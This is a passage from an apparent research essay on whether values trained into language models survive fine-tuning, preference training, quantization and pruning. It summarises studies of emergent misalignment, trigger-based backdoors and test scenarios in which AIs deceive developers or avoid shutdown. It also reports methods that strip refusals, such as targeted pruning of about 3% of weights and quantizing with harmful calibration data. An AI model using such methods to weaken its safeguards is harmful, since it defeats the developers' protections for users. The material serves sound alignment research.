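Another experiment by Marek and colleagues shows that a model can lose a skill that the new data never contradict. They trained a model with 2 million parameters on addition, then on reversing digits, sorting them, and adding modulo 1,000. Each problem began with the name of its task, which could have worked like a trigger, but the model's accuracy on earlier tasks still collapsed as it learned each new one. Replay eliminated this forgetting. The tasks probably shared many weights because they used the same digits in the same format.

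Whether a trained value survives later training depends on how often the original data showed it and on how much the later examples use and change the weights that produce the old behaviour. This overlap can protect a value rather than weaken it if the later examples exercise the value correctly, as replay does.

Souly and colleagues trained Pythia 6.9B, an open model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. At least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining weakened the behaviour only slowly, but 250 steps of fine-tuning on German questions with English answers almost eliminated it. The fine-tuning examples directly concerned which language to answer in, while the pretraining text mostly did not. The two kinds of training also used different methods, so this difference in content may not explain the whole result.

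A similar pattern appears in *Conditional misalignment* by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026). Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. After further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless chats, it almost never did so on standard tests. When a system prompt asked it to format answers like code, the rate was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41%. Models trained on data that was 90% insecure code did so 25% of the time with the same prompt, so the chats evidently removed most of the problem even where they overlapped least with the original training.

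General values can be more exposed to further training than rarely used behaviours. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied a version of Qwen3-32B trained to apply a philosophy of impermanence to many kinds of question. This training had made it less likely to choose murder or to copy itself elsewhere in test scenarios. They then fine-tuned it on generic instructions with Qwen's own answers. At the worst point it had lost 88% of the improvement, compared with 39% for a version also trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy. Each result comes from a single run. The generic examples had nothing to do with murder or escape, but if the model had learned to apply its philosophy to any question, every answer without it would have trained the model away from doing so.

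### A worked contrast

Suppose a model has two trained values. One is a general habit of refusal, which makes it turn down 88% of dangerous requests but also about 2% of ordinary ones. The other is narrow. When someone wants help with another person's medical records, the model asks whether that person has agreed. It asks in 88% of these cases and almost never in others. A company then fine-tunes the model on 10,000 customer emails, each paired with a direct answer.

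Let the probability of each behaviour be σ(*b* + *u*), where *b* is its score on any request and *u* is the amount added by the relevant cue, either danger or medical records. On an ordinary request *u* is absent, so the probability is σ(*b*). None of the emails contains either cue, so training leaves both values of *u* alone. Each email lowers *b* by the learning rate times the current probability of the behaviour on that email. With a learning rate of 0.1, the results are:

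| | General refusal | Asking about consent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting *b* | −4 | −12 |
| Added by the cue, *u* | 6 | 14 |
| Probability on an ordinary email | 1.8% | 0.0006% |
| *b* after 10,000 emails | −6.96 | −12.006 |
| Probability with the cue, before | 88% | 88% |
| Probability with the cue, after | 28% | 88% |

Training on the emails weakens refusal because the model was slightly inclined to refuse them, and each direct answer reduced that inclination. It hardly affects whether the model asks about consent, because the model was never going to ask that when answering them. The calculation doesn't include how often each value appeared in the original training, although that could have influenced the starting scores.

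Real models share weights between behaviours much more than this one does. Llama 3.1 8B lost most of its refusals after training on only 100 harmless examples, and the question about consent could disappear too if the weights that recognize medical records also help to answer customer emails. Narrow behaviours also miss relevant cases. A model that asks about consent only when the words "medical records" appear will not ask when someone wants help reading a neighbour's blood test.

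## Does training favour broad rules over exceptions and minority views?

A model that asks about consent only when someone mentions medical records has learned a narrow rule. Many models instead learn a rule much broader than their examples. The compression view predicts this whenever the broad rule is shorter than the narrow one and fits the examples equally well. A model that learns the broad rule has failed to learn the value faithfully, even before any further training.

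### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, and the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley's group found it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before the finding was published had not expected it. That paper also reproduced the effect in three model families, in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, and with the smallest kind of LoRA adapter. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, or unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, has the same effect.

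The compression view explains this the same way it explains the old bird names. The rule "give bad advice" is shorter than "give bad advice about medicine" and fits the examples equally well. A base model's training data also describes many malicious people, so specifying such a character should take few bits.

Li and colleagues found something less tidy. They fine-tuned models on four harmful datasets, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and tested them on 822 prompts that someone could answer harmfully. Before the fine-tuning, they had measured how far each prompt was from the average training prompt in the original model's internal activity. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers to it, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. (They averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer that worked best,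 so individual prompts must be harder to predict.)

The same content produced about half as much misalignment when it appeared as code instead of advice. The models also did not share a single internal "direction" for misalignment. In Olmo, the direction produced by medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the one produced by financial advice, but −0.04 with the one produced by insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. These models seem to have learned rules that apply less strongly to cases less like the training examples, whereas a learner that simply chose the shortest rule would have ignored the subject of the examples.

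### Forcing a model to learn the narrow rule

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice made the model broadly misaligned. They then mixed in good advice on other subjects, but this still happened when only a sixth of the data was bad. When they added enough good advice to prevent it, the model rarely gave bad medical advice either.

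A penalty on changes outside medicine worked. The researchers collected good and bad advice on other subjects, and during training they penalized the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models on that text.

| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Mixed with 12 times as much good advice | under 5% | 0% |
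| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

The compression view doesn't easily explain why mixing failed. Once the data contain good advice on other subjects, the shortest accurate rule has to mention medicine, and a pretrained model should need very few bits to encode "if the question is about medicine". When Clarke and colleagues added examples of other users getting modern bird names, their model did learn to treat Michael differently. It is unclear why a model would learn a condition based on a user's name more easily than one based on a subject.

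To find out why training favours the general solution, Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general versions of three small add-ons, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. Two were LoRA adapters, and the third was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The team first tested efficiency, meaning how low a loss an add-on reaches for its size, by scaling each add-on up and down and measuring its loss on the medical training data. The general versions reached a lower loss, usually at a smaller size, and their loss was still lower when each version was at its own best size.

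The second test was of stability. They replaced each add-on *x* with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

where *y* is noise at right angles to *x*. At ε = 0.6, for example, the result is 0.8 of the original plus 0.6 of noise. The narrow solution's loss rose faster in all three setups. When the researchers removed the KL penalty and went on training, the narrow solutions turned back into general ones. Some of the models trained with a weaker penalty had only looked narrow. They gave no misaligned answers at first, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the add-on.

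Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a better-behaved solution by changing the learning rate during training. They report 29 schedules for one model and one dataset, none of which gave a model that fitted the training data equally well and was better aligned elsewhere.

Oddly, a broadly misaligned model does better than the narrow one even on medical questions. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers suggests that the narrow model sometimes fails to recognize a medical question and incurs a large loss when that happens. Suppose it recognizes 95% of them, and gives the crucial word of the bad answer a probability of 0.9 when it does and 0.001 when it doesn't. That word then takes 0.64 bits on average. With a model that gives bad advice everywhere, the word takes only 0.32 bits, even if its probability is just 0.8. Another commenter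 doubted that models often miss medical questions, and the explanation is still a guess.

The general solution also changed the model's output about twice as much as the narrow one did, measured by KL divergence, even on medical questions. So the general solution is usually the smaller change when measured in the weights, but the larger one when measured in the output. The prediction that post-training makes the smallest change that fits its examples means little without saying which measure applies.

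### Good values with qualifications

Most values that developers want come with qualifications. For example, one value in Anthropic's constitution for Claude is to help people with legal but risky choices when the risk falls mainly on themselves. Suppose every training example of this involves someone climbing or diving alone. The condition about who bears the risk then saves no bits in compressing the examples, and the model may learn to help with risky plans in general, including taking a small child up a cliff.

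The obvious remedy is to include cases where the broad rule should not apply, such as the climber with the child. The experiments on medical advice suggest that a few of these may not be enough. They also suggest that if a qualification depends on a penalty during training, further training on the original kind of example without the penalty may restore the broader rule. Developers can also try teaching the reasons for a qualification, so that it follows from a principle the model already has.

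Broad generalization can also help, since training a model on one good trait may encourage other good behaviour. The results so far are mixed. Jagadeesh and colleagues, cited in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), found that training on specific positive traits can make a model better aligned across many tests. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to be warmer flattered their users and made substantially more mistakes.

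### Training one value at a time

Liu and colleagues measured this kind of spread for 66 fairly concrete values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and preferring reversible actions to irreversible ones. They trained separate copies of four Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models on one value each. Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 synthetic examples per value. DPO used 4,000 pairs from existing preference data for each of 49 values.

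They tested every copy on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If *a* is a model's score on some value before training and *a*′ is its score afterwards, the effect of an improvement is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so it counts as 0.25. A decline is measured as a fraction of the starting score, *a*. Training on a value closed between 26% and 42% of the gap on that value, depending on the model and method. Other values also changed, but less. For Qwen3 8B trained with DPO, the average effect was 0.33 on the trained value, and the average change in the others, up or down, was 0.18. The worst side effect was −0.79, so training on one value removed most of the model's adherence to another.

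Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these side effects before training. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted them, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods used the model's internal activity as it read responses that followed or violated each value, and reached 0.45. No symmetric measure of similarity could have exceeded about 0.89, so much of the pattern of side effects is still unexplained. But the pattern was similar across models and training methods, with an average correlation of 0.76.

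Conditional description length would predict the contrast between 0.05 and 0.45, because it depends on how closely two values are related in the pretrained model, regardless of how similar they sound in English. But Liu and colleagues didn't measure description length, and a theory based on gradients would predict the same contrast, because values that share internal features also share weights.

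A second experiment is closer to a test of survival. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated one of the values into the conversation, asked the model to say more, and checked whether it returned to its values. Models returned more often when the values in their set resembled one another inside the model (a correlation of 0.43). The compression view could explain this, because a model has less to store if six values follow from one disposition. Another possible explanation is that similar values reinforce one another during training.

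### Small weights are not short descriptions

Soligo and colleagues measured efficiency by the size of the weights, but smaller weights do not necessarily mean that the general rule has a shorter description. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) explain why in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. A weight of 0.02234 is smaller than 1/10, but it takes many more bits to write down as a fraction because it is 1,117/50,000. The usual penalties in training depend only on size. L1 adds up the absolute values of the weights, and L2 adds up their squares.

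Abudy and colleagues took six toy languages, such as strings of correctly matched brackets, and for each one obtained a small recurrent network that predicts the language perfectly. They then started a search from that network to test whether the search would keep it under different objectives. The search mutated networks and selected the best ones, because gradient descent cannot minimize a count of bits. For two of the languages, the table shows how much longer the final network's code for new strings was than the best possible code.

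| Objective | Matched brackets | Toy English |
|---|---|---|
| MDL | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Prediction loss with L1 penalty | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Prediction loss with L2 penalty | 10.7% | 21.0% |
| Prediction loss, with only a cap on network size | 15.1% | 39.4% |

Gradient descent also moved away from the perfect solution, though not as far. On matched brackets, the excess rose from 0.8% at the start to 5.0% with the L1 penalty, 4.4% with L2 and 1.0% with no penalty. So training can lose a correct rule that was in the weights at the start.

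MDL doesn't always keep the exact rule either. In a language with two kinds of brackets, it replaced a perfect network of 579 bits with an imperfect one of 327 bits. The smaller network needed only about 9 more bits to encode the training data, so the total was shorter. The same trade-off would lead a model to drop a rare exception to a general habit, and this is one of the few cases in which researchers have observed it. However, the networks in these experiments were tiny, and nobody has run the comparison on transformers.

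Gradient descent's bias towards small weight changes is therefore not the same as a bias towards short descriptions, so the efficiency result alone can't show that compression causes emergent misalignment. The stability result is better evidence because, in the variational code described earlier, a solution that tolerates twice as much noise takes about one bit less per weight. By that measure the general solution probably has the shorter description, although Soligo and colleagues did not calculate the description length.

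### How preference training turns 60/40 into 98/2

Training can also remove a less common view even when the model has enough capacity to represent it. The optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(r/β), where *r* is the reward, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. The reward model learns *r* from raters' choices, usually on the assumption that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B).

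Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a short story. Answer A is encouraging and answer B is blunt, the base model is equally likely to give either, and 60% of raters prefer A. The steps are:

reward gap: ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405

odds of A with β = 0.1: exp(0.405 / 0.1) = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

The trained model gives the encouraging answer about 98% of the time and the blunt one 2%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the general rule that training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. It gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1.

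| Raters' split | Majority answer, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

The calculation does not involve the number of weights or the bits they can hold, so the objective removes the rarer answer and compression plays no part. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that this happens even with unlimited computing power, good data and perfect optimization.

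Compression would have kept the minority view. If a developer fine-tuned the model on answers in the raters' proportions, the loss would be a code length, and a model that also answers 60/40 would give the shortest code. Encoding each rater's choice takes an average of 0.97 bits with that model and about 2.3 with the 98/2 model, so preference training has made the model worse at compressing the raters' preferences.

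Slocum and colleagues attribute the lost diversity to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing average reward. The formula favours the second explanation, because a larger β brings the odds closer to the base model's, and with no penalty the best policy would always give the majority's answer. The base model can also preserve a minority view, but only if it makes that view much more likely than the majority's to begin with. With β = 0.1 and a 60/40 split, the blunt answer would have to start out 58 times as likely as the encouraging one for the two to be equally likely after training.

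Slocum and colleagues' remedy is to split the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model near its starting point and one that rewards variety. When the weight on variety is 1 and two answers start out equally likely, the model matches the raters' 60/40 split. They got the best results with a lower weight, which still favours the majority. Some disagreement among raters is error, and favouring the majority helps filter it out, as taking a vote would.

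Developers sometimes want a model to exaggerate the majority view. If 80% of raters prefer a refusal over a dangerous answer, a model that refuses 99.9999% of the time is better than one that refuses 80%. The same exaggeration preserves values that most raters share and removes those that most don't, such as candour about a bad short story.

All of this describes the best possible policy, but real training may stop well short of it. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, PPO hardly changed a model's stance on immigration even when the preference data consistently favoured one side.

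When two answers earn exactly the same reward, as two correct proofs might, the formula keeps their relative odds the same as in the base model. In practice, the rarer answer can still fade because of how training samples answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy problem with three correct answers. The model learns only from answers it generates. In a batch of eight, an answer with probability 0.6 appears about five times, while one with probability 0.05 usually doesn't appear at all. The common answer therefore gets more reinforcement, becomes more common still, and eventually crowds out the others.

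### Measured losses after post-training

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison with human behaviour. It collected nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments, and measured how much probability base and post-trained models gave to what each person did. This measure is a code length, up to a change of units. Post-trained models were worse at predicting people in almost every direct comparison. The effects are small by the usual standards (0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models), but in the Qwen family the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

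More predictable output explains only part of this, because the post-trained models' single most likely answer also matched people less well. Post-training doesn't always have this effect. Binz and colleagues also tested a model fine-tuned on records of human choices, and it predicted behaviour in new experiments better than its base model did.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two models built from the same base, a reasoning model and a chat model. Averaged over 15 tasks, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the reasoning model and 38% in the chat model. The paper attributes the larger loss to training answers that came from only two teacher models. A model fine-tuned on uniform answers becomes uniform because it has compressed its data faithfully. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model kept at least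 71% of the diversity, and typically 94%. The preference objective is therefore not the only cause of lost diversity, and on these tasks it may not be the main one.

For values, the loss matters most with opinions, which are often divided. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses survey questions asked in many countries. In 56.8% of question-country pairs, no answer had more than 60% support. With β = 0.1, preference training could make a model represent many of these divided publics as nearly unanimous. *PLURAL* (2026) trained models with DPO on preference data from individual countries. Each model moved closer to its country's views, but the models preserved only part of the differences between countries in the data.

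*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) finds that one-sided post-training also makes a model respond less to prompts that describe a different perspective. A minority view that has disappeared from the model's default answers is therefore harder to get by asking for it. The paper proposes that developers specify a rough mix of perspectives for questions on which people reasonably disagree, and train the model to stay close to that mix. Within each perspective, the model would still learn to give the answers that earn the most reward.

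## What happens to safety behaviour when the weights are compressed?

Quantizing or pruning a finished model can weaken a trained value without further training. Because both methods literally compress the weights, they are the most direct test of the prediction that rarely used values fail before everyday abilities.

### Rounding and deleting weights

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a few allowed values. With *N* bits per weight, a common rule sets the gap between those values at

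spacing = largest absolute weight in the group / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. With 4 bits, the spacing between allowed values is 0.8/8 = 0.1, so a weight of 0.32 rounds to 0.3. If safety training had raised that weight to 0.34, it would still round to 0.3, and the change would be lost. With 8 bits, the spacing is 0.8/128 = 0.00625, so the two weights round to about 0.319 and 0.338, and nearly all of the change remains.

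Suppose compression rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1. If a weight starts on an allowed value, rounding erases any change smaller than 0.05. But if training moves a weight from 0.345 to 0.355, its rounded value jumps from 0.3 to 0.4. When training shifts many weights by 0.01 each, about nine in ten round to the same value as before and the rest move by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.01. The change is now concentrated in a few weights, though, and every weight has a rounding error of up to 0.05. We can't tell from this arithmetic alone whether a behaviour survives.

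Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. The simplest method deletes the smallest ones. Wanda instead multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input on some sample text, known as calibration data, and deletes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.05 with inputs around 10 scores 0.5, so Wanda deletes it later than a weight of 0.3 with inputs around 1, which scores 0.3. If the sample text contains nothing to refuse, a weight that matters only for refusals may receive almost no input, and Wanda could delete it even if it is large.

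### What pruned image classifiers lost

In the classic study of uneven damage, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 image classifiers at each of several pruning levels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing half of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, and removing 90% lowered it to 72.6%. But accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average on 637 classes at 90% pruning, on 170 at 50%, and on 119 with 8-bit weights and no pruning. About 50 classes would pass the significance test by chance, so the 68 found at 30% pruning are weak evidence of uneven damage.

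Hooker and colleagues also identified the images on which pruned and unpruned models usually gave different answers. The unpruned models got only 40% of these right, compared with 77% of all images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. This is roughly what the compression view predicts, and it fits Feldman's argument that good learners memorize rare cases. However, 20% of the affected images had wrong or inadequate labels, compared with 9% of the others, so pruning probably also removed some memorized mistakes.

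### Does safety fall more than ability?

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes earlier findings for language models as mixed and cites a report that moderate quantization can make a model harder to jailbreak. Newer measurements are also mixed.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed versions of six small models with their baselines. In nine versions, text quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline or improved, while the share of harmful requests refused fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used GPTQ or AWQ, two popular 4-bit methods that use calibration data to reduce rounding errors. The quality score is a weak test of ability because it measures similarity to a reference text. It rose by more than 8 points in the two worst cases, but this is not good evidence that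 rounding made the model more capable.

The damage depended on more than the number of bits. In Q4_K_M, another nominally 4-bit format, refusals as scored by an AI judge changed by at most 2.7 points, while in AWQ they changed by as much as 57. The internal direction associated with refusal barely changed in the GPTQ and AWQ models, where its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.97. Across all the formats, larger losses were associated with more varied opening words in refusals, which fits the earlier evidence that refusals depend heavily on their first few words.

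*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3 8B Instruct complied with 10.7% of harmful requests at full precision and 21.0% with 4-bit weights. Its average accuracy on 11 general tasks fell only from 67.8% to 65.3%.

In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) also reduced the activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs, to 4 bits. Plain rounding then greatly lowered both safety and general ability, with Llama 3.1 8B's general accuracy falling from 68.0% to 34.9%. With OSTQuant, a more careful method, safety fell more than ability in Llama 3.1 8B but less than ability in Llama 2 7B. Their safety test is multiple-choice, so it may measure knowledge more than behaviour.

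Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested two small Qwen3 models in *Jagged Robustness*. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a minus sign means that safety or ability declined.

| Model and precision | Source | Safety | Ability | Larger fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ 4-bit | Kadadekar | −68.2 | +8.5 (text quality) | Safety |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ 4-bit | Kadadekar | −12.3 | −0.3 (text quality) | Safety |
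| Llama 3 8B, 4-bit weights | Liu and colleagues | −10.3 | −2.5 (general tasks) | Safety |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit weights and activations | Wee and colleagues | −5.1 | −2.7 (general tasks) | Safety |
| Llama 2 7B, 4-bit weights and activations | Wee and colleagues | −1.1 | −2.2 (general tasks) | Ability |
| Qwen3 4B, 4-bit weights | Agnihotri and colleagues | −4.3 | −8.3 (everyday requests) | Ability |
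| Qwen3 1.7B, 4-bit weights | Agnihotri and colleagues | −20.9 | −32.3 (programming) | Ability |

Safety fell more than ability in four of the seven rows, but both of Kadadekar's rows come from the nine cases chosen for showing that pattern. The result also depends on which test is used. Qwen3 4B lost only 1 point on following explicit instructions, so by that measure its safety fell more than its ability. Each of its tests had 300 prompts, so a change of 4 points is hard to distinguish from chance. Its compliance with deceptive requests rose by 11 points, which is less likely to be noise.

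The smaller Qwen3 model largely broke down at 4 bits. The researchers counted 42% of its replies on the safety test as incoherent because they were so repetitive, compared with 3% before compression. Some of its apparent compliance may therefore have been incoherent text that the judge did not recognize as a refusal.

### Unlearned text that comes back

Quantization can also undo training that was meant to remove something. In machine unlearning, developers train a model to forget particular material, such as a copyrighted book, while keeping its other abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that unlearned models which preserved general usefulness retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. (Wee and colleagues cite the 83% as a maximum, but it is an average.)

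One of their experiments used the Harry Potter novels. The scores show how closely a model's continuation of a passage matched the book.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After one unlearning method | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

The last row is a useful control, because quantization did not help a model that had never trained on the novels. The unlearned model's score on questions about related material it was supposed to keep also rose, from 33.7 to 51.3. Quantization seems to have undone much of the unlearning, including its side effects.

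Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the weight changes. Unlearning usually uses a low learning rate and a penalty for losing other knowledge, so most weights round to the same values as in the original model. This can't be the full explanation, because some weights cross a rounding boundary and the average change survives. But a comparison by Liu and colleagues suggests that rounding harms recent training more than random noise does. They added noise to Llama 3 8B's weights until it had lost slightly more general accuracy than it did from 4-bit rounding. The model complied with 14.7% of harmful requests after the noise and 21.0% after rounding.

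Safety can also fail when the weights lose no information. In *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the weights at full precision and approximated only the activations. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful replies rose from 0.2% to 69%, with almost no loss of usefulness. Refusals therefore seem to be fragile for reasons beyond rounding away small weight changes.

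Larger changes to selected parts of the network make unlearning more durable. When the researchers used a higher learning rate on only the most relevant parts, the score on the novels stayed near 16 after 4-bit quantization. But the score on related material fell from 46.5 to 35.5, much more than it did without this change. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, on one test, 4-bit quantization raised the memorization score by less than 5 points with a newer method, compared with 33 with an older one. If safety training behaves like unlearning, the penalties that keep a model close to its earlier version may also make the new behaviour easier to round away.

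### Deleting 3% of the weights, with opposite results

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each weight in Llama 2 7B Chat mattered for refusing harmful requests and how much for ordinary tasks. Deleting the weights that mattered most for refusals stopped the refusals, but it also cut average accuracy on ordinary tasks from 58% to about 35%. They then deleted only weights that mattered for refusals but not much for ordinary tasks. This removed less than 3% of all weights, stopped over 90% of refusals and left accuracy above 50%.

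This shows that people can separate much of a model's refusal behaviour from its other abilities if they look for it. It does not show that ordinary compression removes those weights first, or that refusals take little information to store. Three per cent of 7 billion weights is about 210 million, which could hold about 750 million bits at 3.6 bits each. By comparison, the 13 safety examples in LIMA take up about 16,000 bits.

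Pruning can also make a model safer. Wei and colleagues found that deleting the weights least important for safety slightly improved resistance to some attacks, whereas deleting weights at random made the model less safe. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) removed about 3% of the weights in Mistral 7B, choosing ones that contributed more to unsafe replies than to safe ones. The share of unsafe replies fell from 22.8% to 1.2%.

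The safer model also refused 46.0% of harmless requests, up from 22.7%, and its score on a general test fell from 8.07 to 7.13. Some of the safety improvement may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse. The method also depended on deleting weights in stages and rescoring the rest each time. When the researchers deleted 3% evenly in one pass, unsafe replies fell only to 11.2% and the general score dropped to 2.70. Both papers describe removing about the same share of a 7-billion-parameter model, and the choice of weights determined whether the model became more dangerous or more cautious.

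### What the compression method preserves

Most careful quantization methods try to keep each layer's output close to the original on the calibration data. For weights *W*, inputs *X* and a rounding function *Q*, they minimize

‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖²

This measures distortion, and like the pretraining loss, it counts errors in refusals only to the extent that the data involve refusals. Wee and colleagues calibrated their models on 128 samples of Wikipedia text, which presumably contain few dangerous requests.

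They got better results by changing the objective and keeping the same text. Their loss compares the quantized model with both the aligned model and its pretrained version:

loss = KL(aligned ‖ quantized) − 0.75 × KL(pretrained ‖ quantized)

The first term covers the 500 tokens the aligned model considers most likely, and the second covers the 500 on which the aligned and pretrained models differ most. Minimizing the loss keeps the quantized model near the aligned one and pushes it away from the pretrained one. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the safety score from 57.5% to 60.1%, compared with 62.6% at full precision, and left general accuracy about the same. For Llama 2 7B, safety improved by 0.8 points but general accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

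The calibration data can matter more than the precision. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, tested AQLM, a method that also fine-tunes the model as it quantizes it. With ten ordinary conversations as data, 4-bit Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 18.5% of harmful requests, up from 0.3% at full precision. With ten harmful examples, it complied with 77.4%. The rate with ordinary conversations was still 17.1% at 8 bits, so the fine-tuning probably did more damage than the rounding.

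Chen and colleagues also tried keeping the weights most important for safety at 16 bits while using AWQ to reduce the rest to 4 bits. Under one sampling setting that made the model less cautious, the original complied with 29.8% of harmful requests, the ordinary 4-bit model with 37.1%, and the protected model with 30.6%. If this experiment used the paper's default of treating 60% of the weights as critical, the protected model averaged about 11 bits per weight and would need much more memory than the ordinary 4-bit model.

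Quantization can restore refusals that fine-tuning has removed. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on instructions, in most runs with some malicious examples mixed in, and then reduced its weights and activations to 8 bits. Their objective preserved the fine-tuned model's activations for harmless inputs and used linear probes trained on the original aligned model to move those for harmful inputs away from the region associated with harmless requests. The average rate of harmful replies fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 47.9% to 47.2%. The probes supplied information about safety from outside the fine-tuned model, so this is closer to retraining than to a value surviving compression.

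The prediction that rarely used values fail first is therefore most plausible when the compression method preserves average performance on ordinary text, where refusals count for little. A developer who calibrates only on general text makes refusals count for very little, perhaps without intending to. If the method instead protects the weights behind refusals, or its objective heavily penalises errors on dangerous requests, the model can keep refusing at the same number of bits, or even refuse more often.

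## Can a rarely exercised value be made to last?

Developers can limit the damage from compressing a finished model by choosing what the method preserves, but they have more options when choosing the training data. On the compression view, they could put a value into pretraining, so that elasticity, the proposed pull back toward pretraining, would help preserve it. They could show the value more often, so that learning it saves more bits, or in more settings, so that narrow versions of it no longer fit the data. They could also explain the reasons behind it, so the model can store it as a consequence of principles it already uses.

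Researchers tested all of these remedies in 2026, mostly with synthetic document training. They had language models write many articles, reports and stories describing the intended values, then trained other models on these documents as if they were ordinary text.

### Adding the value to pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026) describes models with 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. Some models also received documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions, such as whether to deceive their developers or avoid being shut down. The AI chose well in one set of documents and badly in the other, and whichever set a model received made up about 1% of its training text. Another model was trained on data filtered to remove most discussion of AI.

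All the models then went through the same post-training, which used about 4 billion tokens of conversations on many subjects and DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers, but no reinforcement learning. The test had 2,671 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned one. When tested after post-training, they also had instructions in the prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

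| Text about AI in the training data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned AIs added in the last 1% of training | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned AIs added in the last 1% of training | 73.5% | 42.6% |

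After identical post-training, the model whose training data included documents about aligned AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The compression view predicts a difference in this direction. Documents that make up 1% of the data are common enough to be worth learning from. The later safety data mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, so it should have done little to change the model's predictions of how an AI would behave in these scenarios.

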